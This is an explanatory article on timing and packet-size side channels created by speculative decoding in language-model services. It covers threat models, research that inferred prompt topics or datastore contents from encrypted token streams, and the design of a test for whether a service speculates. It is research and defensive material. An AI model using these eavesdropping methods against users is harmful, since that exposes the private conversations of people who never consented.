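# Timing side channels from speculative decoding in language-model services

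## What does a language-model service send, and what can an outsider see of it?

A timing side channel lets someone learn about hidden data from how long a computer takes to process it. Services that run large language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, can open such a channel when they produce predictable text faster than difficult text. Speculative decoding, a common way to speed up these models, has this effect. A fast helper program predicts the next few words, the large model checks them all at once, and the answer comes faster where the predictions are good. Someone watching the encrypted connection can't read the words but can measure how quickly they arrive. Carlini and Nasr (2024) published the first attacks that exploit this timing in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, after warning OpenAI in January 2024 and Anthropic in April.

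### From the prompt to the answer

A language model generates text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. In *Looking back at speculative decoding*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2024) give the example of "One small step for man, one giant leap for mankind", which a common tokenizer splits into 12 tokens. In ordinary (autoregressive) decoding, the model must run 12 times to produce that sentence, because each token depends on the ones before it. Every run reads all of the model's parameters from memory, which can be about a terabyte per word for a large model.

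A request may wait in a queue before the model starts on it. In the prefill phase, the model processes the prompt's tokens in parallel and stores the intermediate results in a key-value cache for later use. Prefill ends with the first token of the answer, and the remaining tokens follow one after another in the decode phase.

A user experiences two kinds of waiting. The time to first token runs from sending the request to receiving the first token, and includes the queue and the prefill. The inter-token delay is the time between one token and the next. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) gives typical targets for a chat service of 0.5 to 2 seconds for the first token and 50 to 100 milliseconds for each token after that. For coding and voice, it gives a first-token target of less than 0.2 seconds.

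The time to first token does not reliably indicate the length of the prompt. Many services keep the key-value cache of recent prompts so that a new prompt with the same beginning can skip part of the prefill. *Crossflow* (2026) points out that a long prompt with a cached beginning may need less prefill than a short, uncached one. Reasoning models add a further delay because they generate "thinking" tokens before the answer, often 10 to 100 times as many as the answer contains, according to *PowerSlider* (2026). If the service does not send these tokens to the user, an outsider sees one long delay instead of the thousands of separate delays between them.

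Language-model services stream their answers, sending them in pieces while the model is still generating, so that users don't have to wait for the last token before they can start reading. Carlini and Nasr reported in 2024 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all did this. If a service sent each answer whole, an outsider would see only the total time. A streamed answer of 400 tokens can reveal hundreds of delays in order, and the order carries information that the total does not.

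### What encryption leaves visible

The pieces travel over a connection protected by Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind the "https" in a web address. TLS lets the two ends agree on secret keys, encrypts what they send and detects tampering. Rescorla (2018), in *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, states that only the endpoints can see the data but that TLS does not hide its length. Rescorla (2026), in *RFC 9846*, the current version of the standard, warns that TLS is vulnerable to attacks based on the length and timing of encrypted packets, and that these attacks are particularly easy when there are few possible messages.

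The reason lies in how modern ciphers work. They scramble the bytes without changing their number, apart from a fixed addition. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, write the relation as

size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C

where C is a small constant. Suppose that a service sends each token in its own packet, inside an otherwise identical wrapper. A token of nine letters then makes a packet five bytes larger than a token of four letters, and anyone on the path can measure the difference. The same observer can record when each packet passed, which way it was going and which network addresses it was travelling between. What remains hidden is the text.

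TLS lets an application disguise the true length of a packet by adding meaningless bytes, called padding, but does not add them automatically. *NetEcho* (2025) reports that by October 2025 Cloudflare, a company that relays traffic for many websites, padded everything, while OpenAI and others padded only their web chatbots and not the programming interfaces (APIs) that software developers use. This padding does not change the packet times, because a padded packet still leaves when the model has finished the tokens inside it.

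An outsider measures the inter-packet delay. Apart from network noise, this equals the inter-token delay only if every packet holds exactly one token. Carlini and Nasr found in 2024 that Anthropic's servers for Claude 3 occasionally put several tokens into one packet, so the two delays no longer matched. Speculative decoding can have the same effect, because several tokens become ready at once when the guesses succeed, and the server may send them together. To recover the inter-token delays, an observer must first estimate how many tokens each packet holds, most obviously from its size.

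### Side channels, old and new

A side channel leaks protected information through a by-product of a system's operation, such as the time it takes, the power it draws, or the radio waves it emits. An attacker can use it to infer the information without breaking the encryption. When the by-product is a pattern of network packets, researchers call this traffic analysis.

Website fingerprinting is the best-known case. An attacker visits a list of websites, records the sizes and times of the packets from each, and trains a classifier on the recordings. The attacker then records a victim's encrypted traffic and uses the classifier to find the site that fits best. This can work even when the victim hides the destination behind a virtual private network or the anonymity network Tor. *Network-Based Website Fingerprinting* (2020), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, cites related attacks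 that extracted private details from ordinary HTTPS browsing and others that worked on encrypted video streams such as Netflix. Encrypted phone calls have leaked information in a similar way. Some speech compression methods use more bytes for some sounds than for others, so packet sizes vary with what is said. Carlini and Nasr cite studies that identified the language of a call and even particular phrases in it.

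Carlini and Nasr describe their method as closely analogous to website fingerprinting, with prompts in place of websites. The analogy is limited because a web page loads in roughly the same way each time, while a language model usually picks its tokens partly at random and may answer the same question in different words. A pattern recorded for a prompt is therefore a less reliable guide to the pattern that prompt will produce next time.

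Timing can reveal something about the text only if it depends on the text. In ordinary decoding it depends little on the text, because the model runs once for each token, whether that token is easy or hard to predict.

Speculative decoding lets a large model produce several tokens per run. A drafter that needs little compute, such as a much smaller model, proposes several tokens. The large model, called the target model, checks them in a single run and keeps them up to the first one it rejects, under a rule that leaves the statistics of its output unchanged. One round of drafting and checking is a cycle. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2023) first posted the method in 2022, in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, and give an example in which a sentence of 38 tokens took only nine runs of the target model. Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues (2023) at DeepMind arrived at the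 same core idea independently and described it a few months later in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*. The name and the idea come from speculative execution, in which a processor starts on work before it knows whether the program will need it, for example by guessing which branch the program will take. Speculative execution led to Spectre, a family of attacks that recover secret data a chip accessed while following a wrong guess, and Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) start from this precedent in *When Speculation Spills Secrets*. In a language model the leak is more direct, because the sequence of right and wrong guesses depends on the text.

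Google has used speculative decoding for the AI Overviews in its search engine, and Matias (2026), in *A New Era of Discovery*, credits newer techniques built on it with the current speed of Gemini 3.5 Flash. Speculative decoding belongs to a group of methods, called data-dependent inference, whose speed varies with the content of the text. Some of the others skip layers of the model for easy tokens.

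Language models are slow, which makes these variations unusually easy to time. A classical timing attack may have to detect whether a piece of data was already in a processor's cache, a difference of around a microsecond or less that irregular network delays can easily hide. In the DeepMind experiments of 2023, Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, took 14.1 milliseconds to produce one token on 16 of Google's TPU v4 chips. Each run avoided by a good guess therefore saves about 14,000 microseconds, and many commercial services aim for delays several times longer. Differences this large can still be detected across the internet, but Wei and colleagues note that congestion and server load considerably disturb the times between packets, so they base their attacks on packet sizes.

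### Four observers

What an observer can learn depends on their position. Four positions recur in the research, and they differ in what the observer sees and can influence.

| Observer | What they see | What they control |
|---|---|---|
| Passive observer on the network path | Times, sizes, directions and addresses of the victim's encrypted packets | Nothing in the victim's traffic |
| Active attacker | How long the victim's response takes, but not its text | Part of the victim's prompt |
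| Customer timing their own requests | The text and timing of their own answers | Their own prompts |
| Customer sharing the hardware | The text and timing of their own answers, which other customers' requests can affect | Their own prompts, and through them some of what the shared cache holds |

The passive observer could be an internet provider, a government agency, someone who has broken into a router, or a person on the same café wifi. The observer can identify a particular service's packets by their server addresses and port numbers. Carlini and Nasr also assume that the observer can open an account with the service, send it prompts and record the results in advance to collect patterns for fingerprinting. The observer then tries to answer a yes-or-no question about the conversation, such as whether it concerns medical advice, where both answers are equally likely beforehand. An attack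 succeeds if it does better than chance. This is a sensible definition of a leak, but an attack can meet it without coming close to revealing the text of someone's messages.

The active attacker needs a more unusual situation. Carlini and Nasr imagine a malicious company that offers a research tool built on another firm's language model. The company writes the template that surrounds each user's question. The question and reply stay private on the user's device, but the company can have the device send the same question several times with different text around it and time each response. This resembles a chosen-plaintext attack in cryptography, in which an attacker picks some of what the victim encrypts. Carlini and Nasr concede that the assumption may seem extremely strong. Any result that depends on it provides little evidence about users who type directly into a chatbot.

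An ordinary customer is one of the two endpoints, so they have no encryption to get around. They can send easy and hard prompts and compare the speeds, which tells them something about how the service runs its model but nothing directly about other users. The exception is a service whose drafter copies its guesses from a private store of documents. Wei and colleagues consider a malicious user who crafts prompts and counts the tokens that arrive in each cycle to find out what the store contains.

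The customer who shares hardware with a victim usually exploits the cache of earlier prompts, and does not rely on speculative decoding. McDonald and Bar Or summarise work by Zheng and colleagues in which an attacker sends trial prompts to a machine that also serves other people. If a trial prompt begins like one that somebody else sent recently, the machine reuses the stored results and the answer starts sooner, so the attacker can test guesses about the other person's prompt by timing the answer. The signal is mostly in the time to first token. McDonald and Bar Or inserted random spaces into their own test prompts so that cached results would not distort their measurements. Sharing affects the later tokens too. Services process several users' requests together on the same chips (request batching), so the speed of each answer depends partly on the load from other requests, which is noise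 for the other three observers.

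## Why does speculative decoding make speed depend on the text?

Each cycle of drafting and checking takes roughly the same time but produces more tokens when the text is predictable, because the target model accepts more of the drafter's guesses.

### One cycle, step by step

In each cycle, the drafter proposes k tokens to follow the prompt and the answer so far. The target model then runs once over the whole sequence and calculates the probability of every possible token at each drafted position and at the position after the draft. The server checks the draft from left to right and accepts tokens until it rejects one. It replaces the rejected token with one based on the target model's probabilities and discards the rest of the draft, because it followed from the rejected token. If the server accepts all k tokens, it adds one more using the target model's probabilities for the position after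 the draft. Each cycle therefore produces at least one token and at most k + 1.

vLLM (2026), the project behind a widely used open-source program for serving language models, gives an example in which the drafter proposes "sunny and warm outside". The target model agrees with "sunny" and "and" but selects "clear" where the drafter had "warm". The server drops "outside", and the cycle yields three tokens: "sunny and clear".

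The method saves time because checking several tokens takes about as long as generating one. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, describes the time for one run on a single chip as the larger of two quantities:

run time = max(parameter bytes / memory bandwidth, 2 × parameters × tokens processed / arithmetic speed)

Each run of the model needs time to read the parameters from memory and time to do the calculations. A chip that serves only a few users spends most of each run waiting for the parameters, so it can process four more tokens per user in almost the same time. Barrow (2026) stresses in *Why is Speculative Decoding Fast?* that speculative decoding needs more arithmetic in total than ordinary decoding. It is faster because it uses arithmetic capacity that would otherwise be idle.

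### Why the words give nothing away

Write p(x) for the probability that the target model gives to a token x, and q(x) for the probability that the drafter gives to it. The server accepts a drafted token with probability

min(1, p(x) / q(x))

It always accepts a token to which the target model gives at least as much probability as the drafter does. It sometimes rejects a token that the drafter overrates. After a rejection it draws the replacement from the residual distribution, which covers only the tokens that the drafter underrated:

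r(x) = max(0, p(x) − q(x)) / Σ max(0, p(y) − q(y)), with the sum taken over all tokens y

Suppose that the drafter gives "warm" 80%, "clear" 10% and "cold" 10%, while the target model gives them 60%, 30% and 10%. The drafter proposes "warm" 80% of the time and the server accepts it with probability 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75, so "warm" enters the text 60% of the time. The server always accepts "clear" and "cold", which contribute 10% each. In the remaining 20% of cases, the server rejects "warm" and picks "clear", the only token to which the drafter gave a lower probability than the target model did. That brings "clear" to 30%. All three tokens therefore appear exactly as often as they would if the target model generated the text alone.

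Leviathan and colleagues prove that this holds for any drafter and any target model. The drafter proposes x and the server accepts it with probability q(x) × min(1, p(x)/q(x)), which equals min(p(x), q(x)). Rejections followed by a draw from the residual distribution supply the missing p(x) − min(p(x), q(x)), and the two parts add up to p(x). Summing the accepted part over all tokens gives the mean acceptance rate:

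acceptance rate = Σ min(p(x), q(x)) = 1 − TV(p, q)

TV is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that the two distributions give each token. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no token in common. The acceptance rate is therefore the overlap between the two distributions, which is 0.8 in the example.

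A poor drafter slows generation but does not change the statistics of the text. A user therefore cannot tell from the words of the answers whether the service uses speculative decoding, but may be able to tell by timing them.

Chen and colleagues state that the guarantee holds "within hardware numerics", because chips round their results. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding*, found that rounding affected answers even without speculation, so a small change in wording is not evidence of speculation. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, the same prompts and always took the most probable token. Answers averaged 737 tokens when the server handled one request at a time and 674 when it handled 32 together.

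Some drafting methods gain speed by giving up the guarantee that the output distribution matches the target model's. *Speedbumps* (Jones, Yuan and Maffeis, 2026) notes that, with random sampling, two of these methods, Medusa and Hydra, accept any token to which the target model gives a high enough probability. *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines six other relaxed acceptance rules that also change the output distribution. A service that used one of these rules could in principle leave a statistical trace in its text as well as in its timing.

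### From acceptance to speed

Let a be the acceptance rate, and assume that it is the same for every drafted token. A cycle always produces one token. It produces a second if the server accepts the first guess, which has probability a, and a third if the server accepts the first two, which has probability a². The expected number of tokens per cycle is therefore

1 + a + a² + … + aᵏ = (1 − aᵏ⁺¹) / (1 − a)

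If a drafter proposes four tokens at 5 milliseconds each and the target model takes 40 milliseconds to check them, a cycle lasts 4 × 5 + 40 = 60 milliseconds. On easy text, with an acceptance rate of a = 0.8, a cycle yields 3.36 tokens on average, or one every 17.9 milliseconds. On hard text, with a = 0.4, it yields 1.65 tokens, or one every 36.4 milliseconds. Ordinary decoding would take 40 milliseconds per token on both. Below an acceptance rate of about 0.34, speculative decoding would be slower than ordinary decoding.

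The averages hide an uneven rhythm. With the same numbers, cycles divide up as follows:

| Tokens produced by the cycle | Easy text (a = 0.8) | Hard text (a = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 16.0% | 24.0% |
| 3 | 12.8% | 9.6% |
| 4 | 10.2% | 3.8% |
| 5 | 41.0% | 2.6% |

Four cycles take 240 milliseconds. They might produce 5, 5, 2 and 5 tokens on an easy passage, for a total of 17, but only 1, 1, 2 and 1 on a hard passage, for a total of 5. Ordinary decoding would produce 6 tokens in the same time on either passage.

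If the server sends each token in its own packet, an eavesdropper sees the packets from one cycle arrive almost together, followed by a pause of about 60 milliseconds. If the server puts the whole cycle into one packet, the packets arrive every 60 milliseconds regardless of the text, and only their sizes vary.

The formula is only an approximation. Leviathan and colleagues tested it on translation with Google's 11-billion-parameter T5-XXL model. With a drafter of 77 million parameters, the formula predicted a speedup of 3.2 times, and they measured 3.4. With a drafter ten times larger, it predicted 2.5 times, and they measured only 1.7. They attribute the gaps to differences in implementation and to the formula's assumption of a constant acceptance rate. Real answers alternate between easy and hard stretches, and an eavesdropper hopes to detect these changes.

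The acceptance rate also differed between tasks in the same experiments. When T5-XXL always chose the most probable token, the smallest drafter's rate was 0.75 for translation and 0.65 for summaries of news articles. With random sampling, the rates fell to 0.62 and 0.53.

TecnoAndroid's *Gemma 4 12B accelera su llama.cpp* describes a 2026 test of Gemma 4 12B, an open Google model, on a consumer graphics card. Without a drafter, the model wrote structured data (JSON) at 74.7 tokens per second, computer code at 75.5 and a short story at 75.8. With Google's drafter proposing up to three tokens per cycle, the data reached 199.4 tokens per second and the code 205.4. The reported average of 179 across the three implies about 130 for the story. The drafter therefore widened the gap between the fastest and slowest text from less than 2% to more than 50%. The test used one machine with one user and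 no network, so it shows the difference at its source but not how much of it an eavesdropper could detect over a network.

### How drafters differ

The drafter determines which text counts as easy, how large a burst can get and how long a cycle lasts. The original method uses a separate, smaller language model that drafts one token at a time, so each extra guess lengthens the cycle. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, one run of the drafter took about 12.5% as long as one run of a 70-billion-parameter target model, and an estimated 37.5% as long as one run of an 8-billion-parameter target model.

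Other drafters are attached to the target model. Medusa adds prediction heads, small layers that guess several later tokens at once, and Hydra makes each guess depend on the ones before it. In multi-token prediction, developers train such layers together with the model. Reusing one layer for several guesses makes the later guesses less reliable. Liu and colleagues measured acceptance rates of 0.92, 0.68 and 0.38 for the first, second and third drafted tokens on science questions with the open model GLM-4.5-Air. Full bursts, in which every guess is accepted, are therefore much rarer than the first rate alone suggests.

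The EAGLE family drafts with a small network that takes the target model's internal calculations as input. EAGLE-3 combines information from near the beginning, middle and end of the target model. Lookahead decoding has no separate drafter, because the target model generates candidate phrases for later positions during its normal runs. Retrieval methods copy their guesses from existing text. Prompt lookup, also called the n-gram method, finds where the latest words occurred earlier in the conversation and proposes what came next. REST searches an external datastore.

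Jones and colleagues mainly study prompts built to cause rejections, but they first measured seven drafters on unaltered prompts. The target model was Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, which ran one request at a time and always chose the most probable token. The table gives the average number of tokens per cycle.

| Drafter | School mathematics | Writing code | Summarising news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate small model | 2.38 | 2.75 | 2.44 |
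| Medusa | 2.65 | 2.70 | 2.11 |
| Hydra | 3.74 | 3.86 | 2.88 |
| EAGLE | 4.03 | 4.27 | 3.39 |
| EAGLE-2 | 4.97 | 5.28 | 4.08 |
| EAGLE-3 | 5.93 | 6.36 | 5.68 |
| Prompt lookup | 1.75 | 2.09 | 2.12 |

Medusa, Hydra and all three versions of EAGLE produced their fewest tokens per cycle on summaries, while prompt lookup produced its most, since a summary often repeats phrases from the article. The same kind of answer can be fast on one service and slow on another, so patterns an attacker has recorded from one drafter may not fit a different one. A better drafter does not necessarily give a stronger signal. EAGLE-3 was the fastest of the seven, but its speed varied least between tasks in relative terms (by 12%, against 34% for Hydra).

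The survey *Unlocking Efficiency in Large Language Model Inference* (2024) compares methods including lookahead decoding on the larger Vicuna-33B. Across four kinds of task, the speedup from lookahead decoding ranged only from 1.21 to 1.46 times, while the speedup from prompt lookup ranged from 1.06 to 1.98 times. Methods that copy text, such as prompt lookup, give a speedup that depends heavily on whether there is matching text to copy.

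Newer drafters predict a whole block of tokens in parallel. DFlash does this in a single run of a small network, so longer drafts add little drafting time. Yu, Mu and Ran (2026), in *Supercharging LLM inference on Google TPUs*, report an average speedup of 3.13 times with DFlash, but nearly six times for mathematics and coding. Guessing positions independently can produce mismatched phrases, such as vLLM's example "of problem", a mixture of "of course" and "no problem". DSpark, developed at DeepSeek and Peking University, adds a light correction that adjusts each guess to the one before it (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026, *DSpark*).

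DSpark can also estimate how likely each guess is to succeed and submit only the more promising part of the draft. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek describes a version that drafts five tokens and chooses how many to check for each request based on these estimates and how busy the system is. The largest possible burst then changes from one moment to the next, which makes the drafter's settings harder to infer from outside. In *AdapTive-LeArning Speculator System (ATLAS)*, Together AI, a company that runs open models for customers, describes a drafter that keeps adapting to each customer's workload. The same text may therefore produce a different timing pattern a week later.

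### How acceptance varies within and between answers

Liu and colleagues ran the most detailed study of acceptance, using vLLM software on Nvidia H100 chips. To see how far each drafter could get, they let it propose up to 20 tokens at every position in an answer, recorded how many tokens the target model would have produced in that cycle, and then moved forward by one token. Their figures therefore show how many tokens a cycle could produce from each position. Services usually draft far fewer tokens, which shortens the longest bursts.

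The number of tokens produced per cycle varied within answers, between answers to similar requests, and between kinds of task. On a code-editing task with Llama 3 70B, most requests averaged between 2.7 and 7.4 tokens per cycle with EAGLE, between 5.6 and 18.3 with a separate small model, and between 1.1 and 15.0 with prompt lookup. EAGLE's output was steady from cycle to cycle, while prompt lookup often produced a single token and occasionally a run of more than 15, typically where the answer repeated a function or class definition from the prompt.

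A long burst from a copying drafter therefore suggests that the answer is repeating earlier text. Liu and colleagues measured the overlap between prompt and answer with BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 that counts shared phrases. For Llama 3.1 8B, prompt lookup sped up generation more than both EAGLE and EAGLE-3 once the score passed about 0.6. When it drafted five tokens, its speedup was up to twice theirs.

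Speed also depended on position within the answer. When Qwen3-8B reasoned at length about science questions, prompt lookup became more successful as the text went on, because variables, equations and phrases recurred. In the longest answers, the rate rose from about 2.7 tokens per cycle to 5, then fell near the end, probably because the model had stopped reasoning and begun to write its conclusion. An observer could follow that change directly only if the service streamed the reasoning, which many do not.

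### What load does to the gain

These acceptance measurements are a poor guide to speed on a busy server. Speculative decoding depends on idle arithmetic capacity. Batching requests fills that capacity, and every rejected guess then takes capacity from useful work. Liu and colleagues found that EAGLE's speedup for Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics fell from 1.73 times to 1.21 times as the number of requests processed together rose from 1 to 128.

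Kong, Shavit and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable Latency Model for Speculative Decoding in LLM Serving*, explain this with a simple model. The time L to complete a request has a fixed part, C₁, and a part C₂ for each request in progress. The average number of requests in progress equals the arrival rate R multiplied by L, a standard result called Little's law. Hence L = C₁ + R × L × C₂, which gives

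L = C₁ / (1 − R × C₂)

To add speculation, they divide each cost into prefill, drafting and checking. An answer of g tokens needs g/E cycles, where E is the expected number of tokens per cycle from the formula above. Each cycle costs one check plus k runs of the drafter. The speedup over ordinary decoding becomes

speedup = (1 / F) × [1 + (1 − V) × r / (1 − r)]

Here F is the fixed cost with speculation divided by the fixed cost without it, V is the same ratio for the load-dependent cost, and r is the load as a share of what ordinary decoding could sustain. In the measurements, F was always below 1, so speculation helped on a quiet server. V was usually above 1, except at very high acceptance rates, so the gain shrank as load grew. With illustrative values of F = 0.5 and V = 1.2, the speedup is 2 on an idle server, 1.6 at half load and 0.8 at three-quarters load, where speculation is slower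 than ordinary decoding.

Checking a draft takes noticeable extra time in mixture-of-experts models, even on a quiet server. These models use only a few of their parts, called experts, for each token, which saves memory traffic when there are few tokens to process. Checking several tokens at once reduces that saving because different tokens can need different experts. If a model picks 8 of 128 experts at random for each token, one token needs about 6% of them and five tokens need about 28%.

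The model closely matched average completion times across several language-model sizes, but Kong and colleagues set the acceptance rates artificially and excluded overloaded servers. The model describes how load affects speed at a given acceptance rate, not how that rate changes with the text. When real acceptance rates vary, speculation can affect requests unevenly. Kozyrakis (2026) reports in *Cadence* that with the default speculation of SGLang, another serving program, 31.4% of requests to Qwen3-32B under high load ran slower than they would have with ordinary decoding, partly because requests in a batch wait for one another's drafts.

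A smaller speedup does not necessarily mean a smaller leak. In the worked example, easy text arrives about twice as fast as hard text because a cycle yields 3.36 tokens instead of 1.65. If load doubles the time each cycle takes, both arrive more slowly but the ratio stays the same. Noise from other users' requests makes the difference harder to measure, but the ratio shrinks only if the service shortens its drafts. With one drafted token per cycle, the yields are 1.8 and 1.4, so easy text arrives only 1.29 times as fast. A scheduler like DeepSeek's, which checks fewer tokens when the system is busy, may therefore weaken the signal as a side effect.

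### Who uses speculative decoding in late 2026

Speculative decoding has become a standard feature of serving software. vLLM's August 2026 guide covers multi-token prediction, EAGLE-3, DFlash and DSpark. Samarin's *Speculative Decoding* (2026) describes the same four methods as the industry standard. NVIDIA supports DFlash in its TensorRT-LLM software and promotes its use in SGLang and vLLM. Operators can turn on speculative decoding with a single option. For example, *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) includes the command that started a DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash server with five drafted tokens per cycle.

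Operators no longer have to train their own drafter. According to vLLM, Google publishes drafters for Gemma 4, and Red Hat offers them for models including Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS. DeepSeek, LightSeek and others also provide drafters.

Fewer statements concern live services. Besides Google's use of the technique in AI Overviews, DeepSeek says DSpark speeds up its online serving of V4.1-Flash, and Together AI offers its adaptive drafter to customers. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) reports choosing DSpark over multi-token prediction for a model with 285 billion parameters and drafting seven tokens in parallel. According to Thoughtworks' *Speculative decoding*, the vLLM project calls speculation increasingly standard for large mixture-of-experts models and says it is already used in production. None of these statements covers the models behind ChatGPT or Claude, and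 a service whose serving program supports speculative decoding may not have turned it on.

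## Can an outsider tell that a service uses speculative decoding?

Anyone with an account can test whether a service answers predictable prompts faster than difficult ones. A clear difference shows that the service uses data-dependent inference. Attributing the difference to speculative decoding requires more detailed evidence, because other techniques also speed up predictable text. No published study appears to have settled the question for a commercial service.

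### The test on GPT-4

Carlini and Nasr compared three releases of OpenAI's GPT-4. They wrote a set of easy prompts, such as "count from 1 to 100", and a set of hard ones, such as a request for a program that checks whether a number is prime. Every answer was longer than 100 tokens, and they measured how long the first 100 took.

The June 2023 release was equally fast on both sets of prompts. The GPT-4 Turbo preview, which OpenAI released in November 2023 and January 2024 at half the price, was about 10% faster on the easy prompts, a small but statistically significant difference. The official GPT-4 Turbo of April 2024 was twice as fast on the easy prompts. Carlini and Nasr suspect that OpenAI had little time to build efficient inference for the first release.

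Carlini and Nasr also plotted the delay before each token for an OpenAI model that they do not name. They used two prompts, "generate the first 50 numbers" and "generate 50 random numbers", and collected 100 answers to each. The delays were similar at first. At the 50th token, the answers that counted in order changed to a pattern of one delayed token followed by two very fast ones, while the random-number answers kept the original pattern. Carlini and Nasr suggest that the service had switched to another way of generating text.

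Speculative decoding would produce this rhythm if each cycle yielded three tokens. That alone does not explain why the change came so late, since the tenth number in a sequence is as easy to predict as the thirtieth. A server that started speculating only after a long predictable stretch would behave like this, but the plot does not confirm that OpenAI's server worked this way.

Carlini and Nasr leave identifying the specific technique to future work. Their attacks work against any kind of data-dependent inference, so their test is good evidence that OpenAI used data-dependent inference in 2024, but only weak evidence that it used speculative decoding.

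Speculative decoding could plausibly make a service generate some kinds of text twice as fast as others. In *Adversarial Prompts for Acceptance Collapse in Speculative Decoding*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran open Qwen2.5 models with a drafter and measured 80.5 tokens per second on code and 37.7 on news summaries, a ratio of 2.1. But a service without speculative decoding would show much the same ratio if it sent easy prompts to a model twice as fast.

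### What speculation should look like

The timing of tokens within an answer is more informative than the answer's total time. Speculative decoding should produce bursts of at most k + 1 tokens, where k is the number drafted per cycle, separated by pauses of roughly equal length. Large bursts should be more common when the text is more predictable.

The measurements by Wang and colleagues show how steady the pauses can be. Dividing the tokens per cycle by the tokens per second gives the approximate length of a cycle:

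| Text | Tokens per cycle | Tokens per second | Length of a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 5.9 | 80.5 | 73 ms |
| School mathematics | 6.0 | 81.2 | 74 ms |
| News summaries | 2.5 | 37.7 | 67 ms |

The number of tokens per cycle more than doubled between summaries and code, while the length of a cycle changed by only about 10%.

An outsider who sees tokens arrive one by one has to reconstruct the cycles from the arrival times. Wei and colleagues did this on their own vLLM server, which ran Llama 3 8B with an EAGLE drafter more than 1,500 miles from the client. They changed vLLM to send each token separately, as ChatGPT did, and then treated packets that arrived within 55 milliseconds of each other as one cycle. This window must be long enough to allow for irregular network delays but shorter than the pause between cycles, so the right length depends on the service. On a service with 40-millisecond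 cycles, a 55-millisecond window would join neighbouring cycles and create false bursts.

Detecting speculative decoding is easier if the service sends all the tokens from a cycle in one message. A customer can then read the text in each message and count its tokens, although buffering can also put several tokens into one message.

### Other explanations

Some methods vary the amount of computation for each token. Mixture of Depths, one of the data-dependent methods that Carlini and Nasr list, trains a model to skip layers that a token does not need. Each token still requires its own run of the model, so easy tokens arrive at shorter intervals instead of in bursts. Any number of easy tokens can follow each other at this faster pace.

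Layer skipping doesn't seem to explain the rhythm in OpenAI's number lists. It could produce such a rhythm if the tokenizer splits each item into a number, a comma and a space, because the number might be slow and the two separators fast. But a list of random numbers, which has the same separators, didn't show the rhythm.

Parallel decoding is harder to rule out. It guesses several tokens at once and reruns the model on the whole group until the guesses stop changing. Predictable groups need fewer runs, so it also produces bursts on easy text. Timing alone may not distinguish it from speculation with a drafter.

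A service might also route easy prompts to a smaller, faster model, which would speed up the whole answer. A tester can check for this with a prompt that asks for a difficult paragraph followed by a count to 100. Speculative decoding should speed up the output when the counting starts, whereas a router that chooses one model per prompt should not. The change in timing partway through OpenAI's number lists is therefore hard to explain by simple routing.

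Buffering can create bursts without any drafter. The software between the model and the user may release tokens only every 100 milliseconds, so that a model generating 30 tokens per second appears to produce them in threes. Buffering alone cannot make easy text faster overall, but a service that also routes easy requests to a faster model could show both signs of speculation. If that model were twice as fast, its tokens would arrive in sixes. The spread of burst sizes helps to distinguish buffering from speculation. A buffer fed by a steady model releases nearly the same number of tokens each time, while speculation produces both large and small bursts within a single passage.

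Merged packets, which Carlini and Nasr found with Claude 3, can also look like bursts. When they sent the same prompt to Claude 3 Opus twice, merging misaligned the two recordings. Each token came with about 150 bytes of formatting, so they could use packet sizes to correct for the merging, and the two recordings then showed the same pattern of delays. Repeating a prompt is a useful check because bursts caused by the text should return at the same words whenever the service gives the same answer, while accidental merging should occur in different places between runs.

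Changes in the service's load affect easy and hard prompts alike, but they can still mislead a tester who sends all the easy prompts in the morning and all the hard ones in the afternoon.

### A fair test

A study of a different question is a good model for the design. Epoch AI, a research organisation, measured how the time to first token grows with prompt length on GPT-5.6, Claude 5 and later GPT-6 models. It sent requests one at a time, in blocks that each contained every prompt length once in random order. Its analysis gave each block its own baseline speed and treated much of the noise as extra delay, since queues can delay a response but never speed it up.

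Epoch AI also began every prompt to a model with the same cached text. For Claude Sonnet 5, at 100,000 tokens of context, this reduced the median deviation from 0.318 to 0.136 seconds. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that this is because requests with the same cached beginning reach a smaller set of servers.

A test for speculative decoding would need many easy prompts and many hard ones, because any two prompts may differ in ways unrelated to predictability. The hard prompt that Carlini and Nasr quote asks for code, which many drafters predict well, so it is hard only compared with counting. The easy prompts should include counting and copying a passage from the prompt, because prompt lookup may speed up only the copying.

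Every answer should run past a fixed length, such as 200 tokens, so that the tester can compare the same stretch of each. The tester should also turn off hidden reasoning and start the clock when the first token arrives. Suppose the first token takes 1 second on both kinds of prompt, and the rest take 2 seconds on easy text and 5 on hard text. Including the first second would give totals of 3 and 6 seconds, a twofold difference, even though the service generated the easy text 2.5 times as fast.

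A permutation test can then show whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. The tester sends the prompts in pairs, one easy and one hard, in random order within each pair, and calculates the average difference in time. If predictability made no difference, swapping the labels "easy" and "hard" within any pair would be equally consistent with the data. Ten pairs allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways of assigning the labels. If the easy prompt was faster in all ten, only the true assignment gives such a large average difference in that direction, so

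p = 1 / 1,024 ≈ 0.001

This method doesn't assume the noise has a particular distribution, which helps because internet delays are usually short but occasionally very long. The tester should swap the labels of whole answers, not individual tokens, because the delays within one answer come from the same server at about the same time and so are not independent.

A low p-value shows only that inference time depends on the data. To test for speculative decoding specifically, the tester would compare burst sizes on easy and hard text, look for speed changes within answers, and check whether bursts recur at the same words. Running the same analysis on a private server, with speculation turned on and then off, would show whether the method can detect a drafter across a real network.

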